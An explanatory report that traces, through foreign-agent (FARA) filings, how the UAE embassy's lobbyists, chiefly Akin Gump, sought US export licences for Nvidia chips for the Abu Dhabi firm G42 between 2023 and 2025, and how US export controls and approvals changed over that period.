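# UAE and G42 lobbying for US AI chips, as recorded in foreign-agent filings

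## Background: chip export licences, G42 and the foreign-agent law

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants to be a world centre for artificial intelligence (AI), and it sought advanced chips from the American company Nvidia for that purpose. From 2023, exporters needed a US government licence to send those chips to the UAE. The main would-be buyer was G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. In the same years, the UAE embassy in Washington paid American firms to argue its case, mainly the law and lobbying firm Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld (Akin). The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) required those firms to report their fees and contacts. The US government later approved sales in stages, and in July 2026 it let exporters ship certain advanced chips to G42 without individual licences.

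People disagree about how much the lobbying had to do with this. Registered lobbyists publicly report part of their work, while export officials decide on licences largely in private, so the lobbying is far better documented than the decisions.

### Why the Emirates needed a licence

The controls first applied to China. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of advanced chips, added two entries to its control list: 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers containing them. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send these items to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. BIS gave mainly military reasons. It wrote that China was using such systems to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor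 its own citizens. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, the chips that AI developers most wanted at the time. It did not require a licence to ship them to the UAE.

A chip barred from Shenzhen could still go to Abu Dhabi. The US government began to close this gap in July 2023. NVIDIA's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) records that the government told the company it needed licences for some A100 and H100 products going to certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East". Nvidia named neither the countries nor the customers.

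The general rule came in October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to every country in three existing groups on the US export lists, D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless the country was also in one of two more trusted groups, A:5 and A:6. Group D:1 covers countries that raise US national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise concerns about the spread of missile technology, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China. The UAE was in D:4 and in neither of the trusted groups, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirement already applied to its A100, H100 and three other products.

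BIS also changed its criteria for controlling chips. It now scored a chip by its "total processing performance", which is roughly the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A score of 4,800 or more put a chip under the strictest entry. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, just above the threshold. A data-centre chip scoring as low as 1,600 fell under the same entry if its performance was high enough relative to its area. Without that second test, a buyer could have matched a restricted chip's performance by ordering more, smaller chips.

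The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licence requirements to more countries because of two concerns. The first was that buyers outside China would pass the hardware on. BIS was especially concerned about countries with commercial and research ties to China in AI. The UAE fitted that description, as G42 had Chinese suppliers it later said it was dropping. The second concern was that Chinese companies would use chips located abroad. BIS cited press and other public reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. A Chinese firm that rents time on a server in Abu Dhabi can train a model there without importing anything, so customs checks would not detect it. BIS had not worked out how to police this, and in the same rule it asked cloud companies to comment on possible know-your-customer requirements.

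On paper, though, the Emirates were well placed to get licences. For destinations outside D:5 and Macau, BIS would review applications under a presumption of approval, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. G42 has its headquarters in Abu Dhabi. Doubts about the buyer itself could still defeat the presumption, and most of the argument over G42 was about such doubts.

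### Who decides an application

The applicant is ordinarily the exporter, which may be Nvidia, a server maker, or a cloud company sending machines to its own data centre. The foreign buyer appears on the application as the consignee or end user. G42 could therefore want a licence but have to wait for another company to apply for it.

*Part 750* of the export regulations sets out how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles licence applications. BIS examines the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Within nine days, it settles the easy cases and refers the rest to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may each review an application. They then have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and BIS treats a department that misses the deadline as having no objection.

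If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides first. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote, then to a review board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The regulations allow 90 days for an application to be resolved or to reach the President.

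Reviews can take longer than that limit suggests, because the clock stops during several steps that a sensitive sale is likely to involve. It stops while BIS negotiates conditions with the applicant and while the State Department seeks assurances from the buyer's government about how the buyer will use the goods. It can also stop while officials check the buyer. The need for assurances gives a foreign government a legitimate role in the process. If the US government wants a promise that chips in Abu Dhabi will stay out of Chinese hands, someone in the UAE government has to give it, and the talks that follow are both diplomacy and lobbying.

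Little of this process is public. When a commenter on the 2022 controls asked for fuller licensing statistics, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the law generally requires it to withhold such information unless release is in the national interest. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the departments' recommendations on a G42 application with the dates of lobbyists' calls.

### G42 and its chairman

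G42, founded in 2018, is a holding company with businesses in cloud computing, data centres, health care and data analysis. Its chief executive is Peng Xiao, and its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan.

G42's ownership is part state and part private, with capital from the ruling family and American investors. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, took a stake in 2020 and transferred two technology businesses to G42 as part of the deal. The American private equity firm Silver Lake paid $800 million for a minority stake in 2021. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, which also includes the head of Mubadala and the chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance.

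Two related organisations, Core42 and MGX, come up often in the chip story. Core42 is G42's cloud and computing subsidiary. G42 formed it in October 2023, the same month as the wider chip rule, by merging its cloud business with the IT firm Injazat and the AI developer Inception. Because Core42 rents out computing, the fear about remote Chinese customers applies most directly to it. MGX invests in AI companies and infrastructure. The Abu Dhabi government launched it in March 2024 with G42 and Mubadala as founding partners, and Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs it.

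Sheikh Tahnoon is a brother of the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed. He has been national security adviser since 2016 and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi since March 2023, and he chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, one of the largest sovereign wealth funds. These roles would have given American officials reason to talk to him even if G42 had never existed.

His double role both strengthens and weakens the case for a licence. He runs both the country's security policy and the company receiving the chips, so he can enforce a promise about them, which makes it more credible than one from an ordinary executive. But the UAE official best placed to catch G42 breaking that promise is also G42's chairman. His two roles also make his meetings in Washington hard to classify, which affects what the lobbying disclosures can contain.

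### What FARA makes lobbyists disclose

According to the text published by GovInfo, FARA is meant to let the government and the public know who foreign agents are and judge what they say and do accordingly. The law does not forbid lobbying for foreigners. The Justice Department runs the register of agents.

A guide from ICNL (2026), a legal group that works with nonprofits, reduces the duty to register to a four-part test: a person must register if they are (1) an agent (2) of a foreign principal, (3) engage in covered activities and (4) have no exemption available. Each part is broad. The US Code (GPO, 2017) counts as an agent anyone who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal, and a "request" is a low bar. Foreign principals include governments and political parties, and the law firm guide Covington's *FARA* (2026) stresses that they also include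 foreign companies and individuals. The UAE embassy's lobbyists therefore work for a foreign principal, and so would a lobbyist whom G42 hired directly. Covington, which is paid to interpret the statute, calls it "complicated, arcane, and loosely worded".

The Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists four activities within the United States that require an agent to register: engaging in political activities, working as a publicity agent or political consultant, raising or handing out money in the principal's interest, and representing the principal before a US agency or official. PolicyRisk's *Title 22 Foreign Relations and Intercourse* paraphrases the definition of political activities as those that a person believes will influence, or intends to influence, US officials or any part of the American public about US policy or a foreign government's interests. The activity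 need not succeed, so a call urging a Commerce official to relax chip rules for the Emirates counts even if the official never returns it.

A new agent has ten days to register. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)*, the registrant must submit its contract with the principal, or the terms of an oral agreement, and report its activities and the money it receives and spends. Amendments in 1966 also banned contingent fees, so a registrant cannot lawfully take a bonus for a licence granted, and the fees in the filings are payments for work rather than for approvals.

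After that, the registrant files a supplemental statement every six months. It lists the services performed for each principal, the contacts made, receipts, spending, and political donations. Since the statement is due 30 days after the period ends, a meeting on the first day of a period may not become public for about seven months.

### Reading a contact entry

The most useful part of a supplemental statement is the log of contacts. This entry is invented, but its columns are the ones that matter:

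| Principal | Date | Person | Method | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy of the UAE | 14 May 2024 | Legislative director to a US senator | Email | US–UAE technology cooperation |

The principal is whoever hired the registrant, not necessarily whoever stands to gain. An entry for the UAE embassy can concern G42's chips without mentioning G42. Readers can compare the date of a contact with the date of an export decision, but a contact that came before a decision may not have affected it.

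The person contacted deserves the closest look in a filing entry. Commerce, Defense, State and Energy handle licences under the President, and Congress has no vote on an ordinary chip application. Its members can press officials, hold hearings and write letters, so lobbying a senator's aide can be worthwhile, but it affects the decision only indirectly. An entry naming an official at Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would be stronger evidence of an attempt to influence a licensing decision.

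Log entries give little detail about the method and purpose of each contact. "Email" can mean a long exchange or a single unanswered message. Registrants describe the purpose themselves, usually in a few words, and "technology cooperation" might mean export licences or a university partnership. Registrants must also file copies of the informational materials they distribute in the United States. These sometimes help, because a briefing paper can contain the argument that the log leaves out. Counting entries can be misleading, because one message to forty offices can produce forty entries.

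### What the filings leave out

FARA exempts diplomats recognised by the State Department from registering, as long as they keep to their official functions. A similar exemption covers other foreign officials whose duties are on record with the department. An Akin lobbyist who calls the Commerce Secretary about chips for the UAE embassy must therefore report the call, but if the ambassador makes the same call, no FARA filing has to mention it. This makes the register least complete for the most senior conversations, including those of Sheikh Tahnoon, whose government work is hard to separate from his work as G42's chairman.

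Talks abroad also mostly go unrecorded, because the definition of an agent depends on acts "within the United States". If an American official discusses licences with Emirati officials over dinner in Abu Dhabi, the conversation does not appear in the filings.

American companies lobbying for their own sales are not foreign principals. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to the Gulf and Microsoft wanted to run data centres there. Any disclosure of what they told officials would be in reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), the general law on lobbying in Washington. This leaves a large gap in the foreign-agent filings, because the exporter applies for the licence.

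Some lobbying for foreign companies also appears in LDA reports. FARA exempts agents of non-governmental principals who have properly registered under the LDA, according to the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney. The exemption is attractive because LDA reports, though quarterly, name the issues and the chambers or agencies lobbied but not the individual officials or the dates of contact.

An embassy's lobbyists can never use this exemption, because their principal is a government. Under Justice Department regulations, a company's lobbyists also lose it when a foreign government is the main beneficiary of their work, even if the client on the contract is a private firm and the LDA paperwork is in order. The regulations set no threshold for state ownership. A lobbyist helping Core42 with a narrow commercial problem would have a fair claim to the exemption, but the claim would be poor if the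 lobbyist were pressing for looser chip rules for the whole of the UAE, in step with the embassy and for a company under the national security adviser. Most requests on G42's behalf would fall between these two cases, and the lobbyist makes the initial decision about which register to use.

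## 2023 and 2024: G42's China ties, the first filings and the first approval

Akin Gump's registered client in the campaign for Emirati chips was the UAE embassy, although journalists often describe the campaign as G42's lobbying. Akin Gump's *Supplemental Statement* (2025), which covers July to December 2024, does not list G42 among the firm's eight foreign clients, which were the embassies of the UAE, Japan, Morocco and Cambodia, the governments of Palau and the Marshall Islands, Uzbekistan's foreign ministry, and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund.

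The filing does not establish whether Akin ever worked for G42, because a firm may leave a commercial client off the form if it has registered that work under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. But the embassy hired Akin and paid for everything in the UAE entries, so the filing does not support calling that work G42's lobbying.

### The embassy's firms and what they earned

The embassy paid Akin $3,254,295.81 in thirteen payments in the second half of 2024, about 72% of what the firm received from all its registered foreign clients. Four of the payments were for $170,000 and a fifth was for twice that, which looks like a monthly retainer with larger bills on top. Akin labelled every payment "Services rendered", so the filing doesn't show how much the embassy spent on export controls and how much on arms sales or congressional receptions.

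Akin spent $736,749 of its own on the account. It paid $220,000 to American Defense International and $32,500 to Bullpen Strategy Group, two subcontractors with their own FARA registrations. It paid about $469,000 more to "various vendors," which it did not name, for legal fees, research and research consultants.

American Defense International mostly handled military matters and the war in Sudan. Its *Supplemental Statement* (2025) describes the client as the embassy "via Akin". *UAE Aid Global Response* (2024), the firm's leaflet from that summer, advertised a $100 million aid pledge and the wells and schools that the Emirates had paid for in Chad. In December 2024 the firm circulated a news article about a $1.2 billion sale of rockets and missiles to the UAE. Some members of Congress wanted to block the sale because they believed the Emirates were arming the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese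 paramilitary group.

Gilliland & McKinney, a small law firm, was the subcontractor whose work came closest to the chip question. Its *Supplemental Statement* (2025) lists "sanctions and export control compliance and programs" among the subjects on which it gave advice. The firm received $192,825 in the six months to 30 April 2025, only two of which fell in 2024, and the first contact in its log dates from February 2025. Al-Monitor dates its hiring as an Akin subcontractor to April 2019, more than three years before the first chip controls, so the embassy did not bring it in to work on chips.

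Bullpen Strategy Group's *Supplemental Statement* (2024) covers its press work in the second half of 2023, when BIS extended the licence requirement to the UAE. The firm earned $195,000, at $32,500 a month, and reported dealings with seven news organisations, including the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Politico. It gave the purpose each time as "bilateral relations". Its fuller description of the work mentions Qatar and Qatari state-owned media but not chips or AI. Akin made a single payment to Bullpen a year later, equal to one month at the old rate, so that contract may have been winding down.

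Two other firms registered directly for the embassy. FGS Global, a public relations company, listed the embassy and the UAE's mission to the United Nations as clients in its *Supplemental Statement* (2023). The embassy put FGS on a $5.3 million annual retainer in April 2024 to reach policymakers, journalists, think tanks and business leaders, according to *United Arab Emirates*, a summary of FARA filings on the website ozjf.pages.dev. Terakeet, a search-engine optimisation company, listed the embassy as a client in its *Supplemental Statement* (2024).

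| Firm | FARA number | Main work for the embassy | Reported payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akin | 3492 | Lobbying and legal advice | $3,254,296, July–December 2024 |
| FGS Global | 5666 | Public relations | $2,867,798, August 2024–January 2025 |
| American Defense International | 6567 | Arms sales and Sudan | $220,000 from Akin, July–December 2024 |
| Bullpen Strategy Group | 6504 | Press contacts | $195,000, July–December 2023; $32,500 from Akin, July–December 2024 |
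| Gilliland & McKinney | 6673 | Legal and policy advice | $192,825, November 2024–April 2025 |

These figures should not be added up because they cover different periods and Akin's total already includes the money it paid its subcontractors.

Akin's fees in the second half of 2024, about $540,000 a month, were slightly lower than its average from Emirati clients in 2020 and 2021. *The Emirati Lobby in America*, a report from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, covers every FARA filing for Emirati clients in those two years. It counts 25 firms, 10,765 reported contacts and nearly $64.5 million in fees, of which Akin received $13.5 million, or roughly $560,000 a month.

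The figures for the months in between are less reliable. Everything PR News, a trade site, puts the embassy's payments to Akin at $5,954,638 over the 14 months from March 2023 to May 2024, or about $425,000 a month. The site attributes the sum to one supplemental statement, which cannot be right because each statement covers six months. It also gives a total of $20.2 million in Emirati billings since 2011. That is hard to reconcile with the more than $38 million since 2007 counted by DAWN, a campaign group critical of the UAE, in *Ileana Ros-Lehtinen Former US Congresswoman Is Now Lobbyist Pushing Weapons Sales*.

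Akin's fees did not jump when chips became an issue, even allowing for a large margin of error. The embassy was already paying for one of the most expensive lobbying operations in Washington, and it had the same firms work on chips, or at least had them available to do so.

### China, Microsoft and the cancelled meetings

G42's ties to China were its main problem in Washington. The most public criticism came from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, usually called the House China committee. In January 2024 its chairman, the Republican Mike Gallagher, asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to consider putting G42 under trade restrictions. He cited the company's dealings with Chinese companies, including the telecoms maker Huawei, and chief executive Peng Xiao's business ties to China. If Raimondo had agreed, the general presumption of approval for buyers in the UAE would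 have been of little use to G42.

By then G42 was already cutting its ties to China. Peng told the *Financial Times* in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Chinese equipment in G42's data centres had given licensing officials an obvious reason to doubt the company. By February 2024 it had also sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

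Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the two companies signed a binding agreement on security and responsible use, with assurances to the US and UAE governments. The deal improved G42's prospects because Microsoft could apply for licences to equip its own data centres in the Emirates, and because it now stood to lose money and a board seat if G42 let Chinese customers in.

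In July 2024 John Moolenaar, who had succeeded Gallagher as chairman of the China committee, and Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42 before the Microsoft partnership went further.

Committee staff had also planned to meet G42 that month, but Reuters reported that the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, stopped the meetings. This probably cost G42 some goodwill among the sceptics the UAE was trying to win over. It also suggests that the embassy had a say in who could question the company, which makes it harder to treat the state's lobbying and the company's as separate. As a diplomat, Otaiba did not have to report any of this in foreign-agent filings.

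Akin's log has no record of the episode either. The firm contacted the China committee's staff several times between July and September 2024, but it recorded those contacts under Palau and the Marshall Islands, two Pacific states whose agreements with the United States it was promoting. It listed no contact with the committee for the UAE.

### Akin's contacts from July to December 2024

For the embassy, Akin logged 171 contacts in those six months. None of the entries mentions G42, AI or chips. Sorted by the purpose Akin gave, they look like this:

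| Stated purpose | Entries | People contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to a charity run, the UAE Healthy Kidney 5K | 96 | State and local officials in South Florida; four members of Congress |
| Request for a meeting to introduce new diplomats and discuss trade | 37 | Aides to 24 senators |
| "Interest in US-UAE Relations" | 25 | Three House Democrats and their staff |
| "Bilateral legal cooperation" | 3 | Justice Department officials |
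| "Export controls cooperation" | 1 | A Commerce Department official |
| Other, including a detainee and regional security | 9 | Mostly congressional aides |

More than half of the 171 contacts in the log are emails sent in December about a fun run. The total, which also counts the vice mayor of Coral Gables, therefore overstates the lobbying for chips.

The description "Interest in US-UAE Relations" is vague, but all 25 entries that use it involve Vicente Gonzalez and Sylvia Garcia of Texas and Adriano Espaillat of New York, or their staff. Many are text messages, and two mention the World Government Summit, an annual conference in Dubai. Akin's political action committee and one of its registered agents, Jose Borjon, each donated to Gonzalez in August and to Espaillat in September, for a total of $3,750. Such donations are routine, and they are legal if the money belongs to the firm or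 the lobbyist. The Quincy Institute found that in 2020 and 2021 Akin and its agents gave about $528,000 to politicians whom the firm had contacted on the UAE's behalf.

Akin began sending the 37 meeting requests on 28 August. Of the 24 senators whose aides received one, 14, including the chairman, Sherrod Brown, sat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export-control law. A discussion of the "trade and economic relationship" with those offices could easily have turned to Nvidia. But the committee also oversees the screening of foreign investment, and the Emirates had a great deal of money to invest in the United States, so the choice of senators does not show whether the requests were about chips.

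When Akin wanted something specific from Congress, its filings could be far more explicit. In late 2020 the UAE was trying to buy F-35 fighter jets, and senators had introduced resolutions to stop the sale. According to the Quincy Institute, Akin sent the embassy's white paper on the F-35 to dozens of congressional offices. Akin and American Defense International then contacted senators dozens of times about the resolutions. Congress could vote on that sale, so lobbyists had a reason to contact offices one by one. There was no such vote on a chip licence. The record on chips in 2024 may therefore be thin because the decision was not up to Congress, rather than because the embassy lacked interest.

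### The September licence and the November call

In September 2024 Semafor reported that the US government had approved a licence for G42 to receive Nvidia H100 chips. It was the first reported approval of advanced Nvidia chips for the company since the licence requirement took effect.

The UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, met President Biden at the White House on 23 September. According to the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024), it was the first visit to Washington by a president of the UAE, and the two leaders discussed deeper cooperation in "advanced technology and investments". Governments like to clear pending business before such a visit. The licensing file is private, so whether they did so here is a guess, but officials preparing the meeting would have had good reason to discuss chips without a lobbyist present.

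Akin's log contains little evidence against that explanation. From July through September, the firm recorded one contact with the executive branch for the UAE. Akin contacted Sharon Yuan, a Commerce Department trade negotiator, about the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a set of trade talks with Asian countries. It listed no contacts at BIS, Defense, State or Energy. But the log starts on 2 July, and officials may have settled much of the question earlier, while Microsoft was negotiating its investment and G42 was dropping its Chinese suppliers.

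The contact that best fits a lobbying explanation came after the approval. On 1 November 2024 Akin recorded a call about "Export controls cooperation", almost certainly with Eric Beane, the only Commerce official named in that part of the log. Beane was deputy under secretary of commerce for industry and security, a post near the top of BIS, the agency that issues chip licences. Of the 171 entries, this is the only one that records contact between the embassy's lobbyists and BIS.

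The call came after Semafor had reported the licence in September, so it cannot have won that approval. It may have concerned the next licence, since G42 wanted far more chips than a first approval would bring. It may also have been unrelated to AI. American officials had been pressing the Emirates for two years to stop traders there from re-exporting restricted goods to Russia, and "cooperation" would be a natural word for that. Akin summarised this part of its work for the half-year as "implementation of best practices in relation to sanctions and export controls", which would cover either subject.

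## 2025: outreach on AI, MGX and G42, and the November approval

Akin's lobbyists began to mention AI by name in January 2025. Between 29 January and 25 March they sent 63 emails on the UAE embassy's behalf, asking for meetings on "priorities and insights related to AI and MGX", according to the firm's *Supplemental Statement* for the first half of the year. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, and G42.

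### The diffusion rule and the emails about MGX

The emails started two weeks after the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, an attempt to ration advanced chips worldwide. The rule set no national limit for 18 close allies and let countries under US arms embargoes buy almost nothing. Most other countries, including the UAE and Switzerland, were capped at 790 million points of total processing performance through 2027, or roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s. Companies that passed a security review could exceed the cap, but the rule was still a serious obstacle for the UAE, which was planning some of the world's largest data centres.

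Akin's UAE entries never mention the "AI Diffusion Rule", although several of its entries for Switzerland do. The firm registered on 12 March as an agent of Switzerland's State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, with the declared aim of changing the country's "tier" status. For the UAE, it reported only that it had advised the embassy on "export controls policy developments", among many other subjects.

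The emails may really have been about MGX, which had news to discuss. In January it had joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in backing Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States. But Akin's choice of recipients suggests that the emails also concerned security. On 18 and 19 March it sent at least 24 of them, to recipients including the House Science Committee and aides to 13 members of Congress. Among the 13 were Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, who lead the Senate Intelligence Committee; Brian Mast, whose House Foreign Affairs Committee oversees export controls; and John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee. Investment and chips were also hard to separate, because Emirati investment was a good argument for selling chips to the UAE, and the same man chaired both MGX and G42.

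Few of these emails seem to have led to meetings. Akin logged five meetings on AI and MGX, four on 24 March and one on 25 March. It also wrote on 4 March to the White House Office of Public Liaison, which deals with outside groups and has no role in licensing.

Sheikh Tahnoon had much better access. He met President Trump at the White House on 18 March, shortly before the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. No one had to report the meeting in a foreign-agent filing.

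### The May agreement and the G42 meetings in June

The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would withdraw the diffusion rule, two days before exporters had to start complying with most of it. On 15 May, while Trump was in Abu Dhabi, the US and the UAE announced an AI partnership centred on a five-gigawatt data-centre campus that G42 would build. A week later G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on that campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Reuters reported that a preliminary version of the agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

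The agreement was a promise about future licences, for which exporters still had to apply, but it was the biggest change in the UAE's position since the controls began. After 25 March, Akin logged nothing about AI until June. Its April and early May entries mostly concern visits by Emirati defence and foreign ministry delegations and the ambassador's requests to see senators. It logged nothing about the UAE between 8 May and 9 June. Akin's registered lobbyists therefore probably did not persuade the administration to make the deal in the weeks before it.

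Akin contacted Congress about G42 only after the deal. Thirteen entries in June mention the company, which no UAE entry had done in the previous eleven months. Most are about arranging meetings, and one refers to an "incoming G42 delegation visit". On 17 June Akin logged five meeting entries for staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee and one for Matt Margulies, a staff member of the House China committee. The five Senate entries may well describe a single meeting with five staff members.

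The meeting with the China committee's staff was a reversal, as the UAE's ambassador had stopped G42 from meeting them a year earlier. Akin did not report what anyone said. Neither committee decided on licences, but both could make the agreement politically difficult, so G42 had good reason to answer their questions before the licences came up, to protect a deal the two governments had already made.

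### Arms sales

Even in June, arms sales were more urgent business for the embassy in Congress than AI. Senator Chris Murphy had introduced resolutions to block arms sales, and Akin logged 14 contacts about them on 9 June alone, compared with 13 about G42 in the whole month. Akin's lobbyists telephoned, emailed and held video calls with the staff of senators including Ted Cruz, John Cornyn and Joni Ernst.

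Arms came up again in July, when the House was working on the annual defence bill. American Defense International, Akin's subcontractor, emailed the staff director of the House Armed Services Committee on 10 July and called the chief of staff of its chairman, Mike Rogers, on 13 July. The Washington Examiner's *Registrants Political Activities as of 10/21/2025* (2025), a list of foreign agents' contacts, lists the subject of both as possible amendments "restricting arms transfers to the UAE".

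These entries are much more specific than those about MGX. Akin named the senator, the resolution and the outcome it was worried about. As in the F-35 campaign of 2020, the embassy's lobbyists wrote most plainly about matters on which Congress had a vote.

### The "UAE Preferred" campaign

The embassy was also trying to change how Americans saw Emirati money. In March 2025 it engaged Wael Soliman, a consultant in Alexandria, Virginia (FARA registrant 7530). Under the contract proposal in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit AB* (2025), his firm, Sparkline, would coordinate a campaign called UAE Preferred for the embassy's trade office. Two other contractors, the marketing agency REQ and the public relations firm FGS, would do much of the production.

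Soliman received $153,476 in the six months to 31 July, according to his *Supplemental Statement*. The money covered two instalments of a $200,000 consulting fee, a first payment for a trade map and $8,476 in travel expenses. He reported work on a website, an investment tracker, newsletters, a chatbot about the US–UAE economic partnership and 50 reports on what trade with the UAE meant for each American state. Lobbyists can use such reports to give senators' aides a local reason to care about the UAE.

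The campaign featured AI prominently. A sample of the website from UAE Preferred (2025) has an "AI Story" menu item and a headline crediting Mubadala, G42 and the Emirates' nuclear company with driving American innovation. Another headline links a "New US AI Plan" to the UAE's investment pledge. The site presented G42 as an investor in America, a less contentious subject than its former Chinese suppliers.

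There is little sign that this publicity affected licensing. Soliman reported no contacts with American officials, only with embassy staff, contractors, the news site Al-Monitor and businesses in the UAE. The campaign's LinkedIn page had about 3,000 followers in the sample filed as UAE Preferred's *Informational Materials* (2026). Soliman also answered "no" to the form's question about whether he had labelled each item as coming from a foreign agent, as FARA requires.

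FGS, whose retainer was far larger, reported in a statement filed in March 2025 that it had arranged meetings and briefings for embassy staff with business people, academics, policy groups and journalists, according to *What the UAE record shows*, a page on ozjf.pages.dev. This was broad public relations work, and only some of it can have concerned AI.

### Fees, a double count and donations

The embassy paid Akin $2,348,627.27 in fifteen payments in the first half of 2025. The payments covered all the firm's work for the embassy, including work on Murphy's resolutions and a charity run in Miami. Akin again labelled each payment "Services rendered".

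Anyone who quotes the total at the front of that filing will get the wrong answer. Akin reported $6,322,192.48 from all its foreign clients. But the same fifteen payments, with the same dates and amounts, appear a second time under Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, and the payer in that second list is still the UAE embassy. The total includes both lists:

- Embassy payments, listed under the UAE: $2,348,627.27
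- The same payments, listed under the Saudi fund: $2,348,627.27
- All other clients: $1,624,937.94

Without the repeat, Akin's receipts were $3,973,565.21, and the embassy paid about 59% of that. The repeat looks like a clerical error, and Akin may have corrected it in an amended statement. If not, a careless reader could mistakenly report that the UAE paid Akin $4.7 million in six months, or that the Saudi fund paid it $2.3 million.

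Akin's *Supplemental Statement* for July to December reports $4,144,573.90 from the embassy, which brings the year to $6,493,201.17.

| Period | Embassy payments to Akin | Monthly average | Akin's payments to American Defense International and Bullpen |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | $3,254,296 | $542,000 | $252,500 |
| January–June 2025 | $2,348,627 | $391,000 | $415,000 |
| July–December 2025 | $4,144,574 | $691,000 | $487,500 |

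The jump in payments in late 2025 mostly reflects timing. Over the whole year the embassy paid an average of $541,000 a month, almost exactly what it had paid in late 2024 and slightly less than in 2020 and 2021. A single payment of $1,178,888.65 on 26 December made up more than a quarter of the second-half total. This looks more like a client settling its bills before the new year than a reward for the US government's approval of chips for G42 five weeks earlier, because the embassy made ten other payments in the same two weeks and FARA bans fees that depend on success.

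Akin's spending on subcontractors grew. In the second half of 2025 it paid $275,000 to American Defense International and $212,500 to Bullpen Strategy Group, the press firm, which had received $32,500 a year earlier. Akin also paid unnamed research consultants $355,000 over the year. Gilliland & McKinney, the law firm that advised on export-control compliance, still listed the embassy as a client in its November 2025 *Supplemental Statement*.

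Akin's political action committee gave money to some of the politicians whose offices the firm emailed about AI and MGX. In the first half of the year the committee gave $2,500 each to Ted Cruz and Darin LaHood, $1,500 to Warner and $750 to Zoe Lofgren. It gave $2,500 each to Bernie Moreno and Jon Husted in the autumn. Lamar Smith, a former congressman who works for Akin, gave Moolenaar $2,500 in two donations.

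Akin would probably have made most of these donations without the UAE as a client, so it would be a mistake to treat them as payments for access on chips. The firm has a large lobbying practice, and the same politicians matter to several of its clients. LaHood also appears in its Cambodia entries, and Smith had registered to work for Palau, for which Akin had lobbied the China committee in 2024. The firm's committee also gave $15,000 each to the House and Senate campaign organisations of both parties.

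### From Core42 to the November approval

Akin's last burst of AI contacts, only six, came in the summer. On 25 July it asked the offices of Senators Jacky Rosen and Angela Alsobrooks for meetings with Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary. It twice emailed Senator Bill Hagerty's scheduler about AI cooperation. It also emailed Nels Nordquist on 29 July and Emory Cox on 15 August, both officials at the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy. Akin gave the purpose of both those emails as "G20 and AI cooperation".

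Of the officials to whom Akin openly mentioned AI in 2025, those it emailed at the National Economic Council came closest to having influence over chip policy. The council has no formal vote on a licence, but its staff can join wider policy discussions. The reference to the G20, the group of large economies that the United States was due to host in 2026, suggests an agenda broader than one company's order.

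After 15 August, Akin logged 46 more contacts for the embassy that year, with no mention of AI, G42 or Core42. Two-thirds were requests or meetings about the "bilateral trade and economic relationship". That phrase could cover chips, but every member whose office Akin approached on that subject sat on the House Ways and Means Committee or the Senate Finance Committee, which handle tax and tariff law rather than export controls.

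The licences came during this quiet period. Bloomberg reported in October that BIS had approved billions of dollars of exports for American companies' projects in the UAE, the first under the May agreement. G42 was not among the recipients. Microsoft said in early November that it had received licences in September for chips equivalent to 60,400 A100s, including Nvidia's newer GB300s. The US government was evidently more comfortable with American companies running the hardware than with supplying it to G42, even after G42 had spent two years cutting its Chinese ties.

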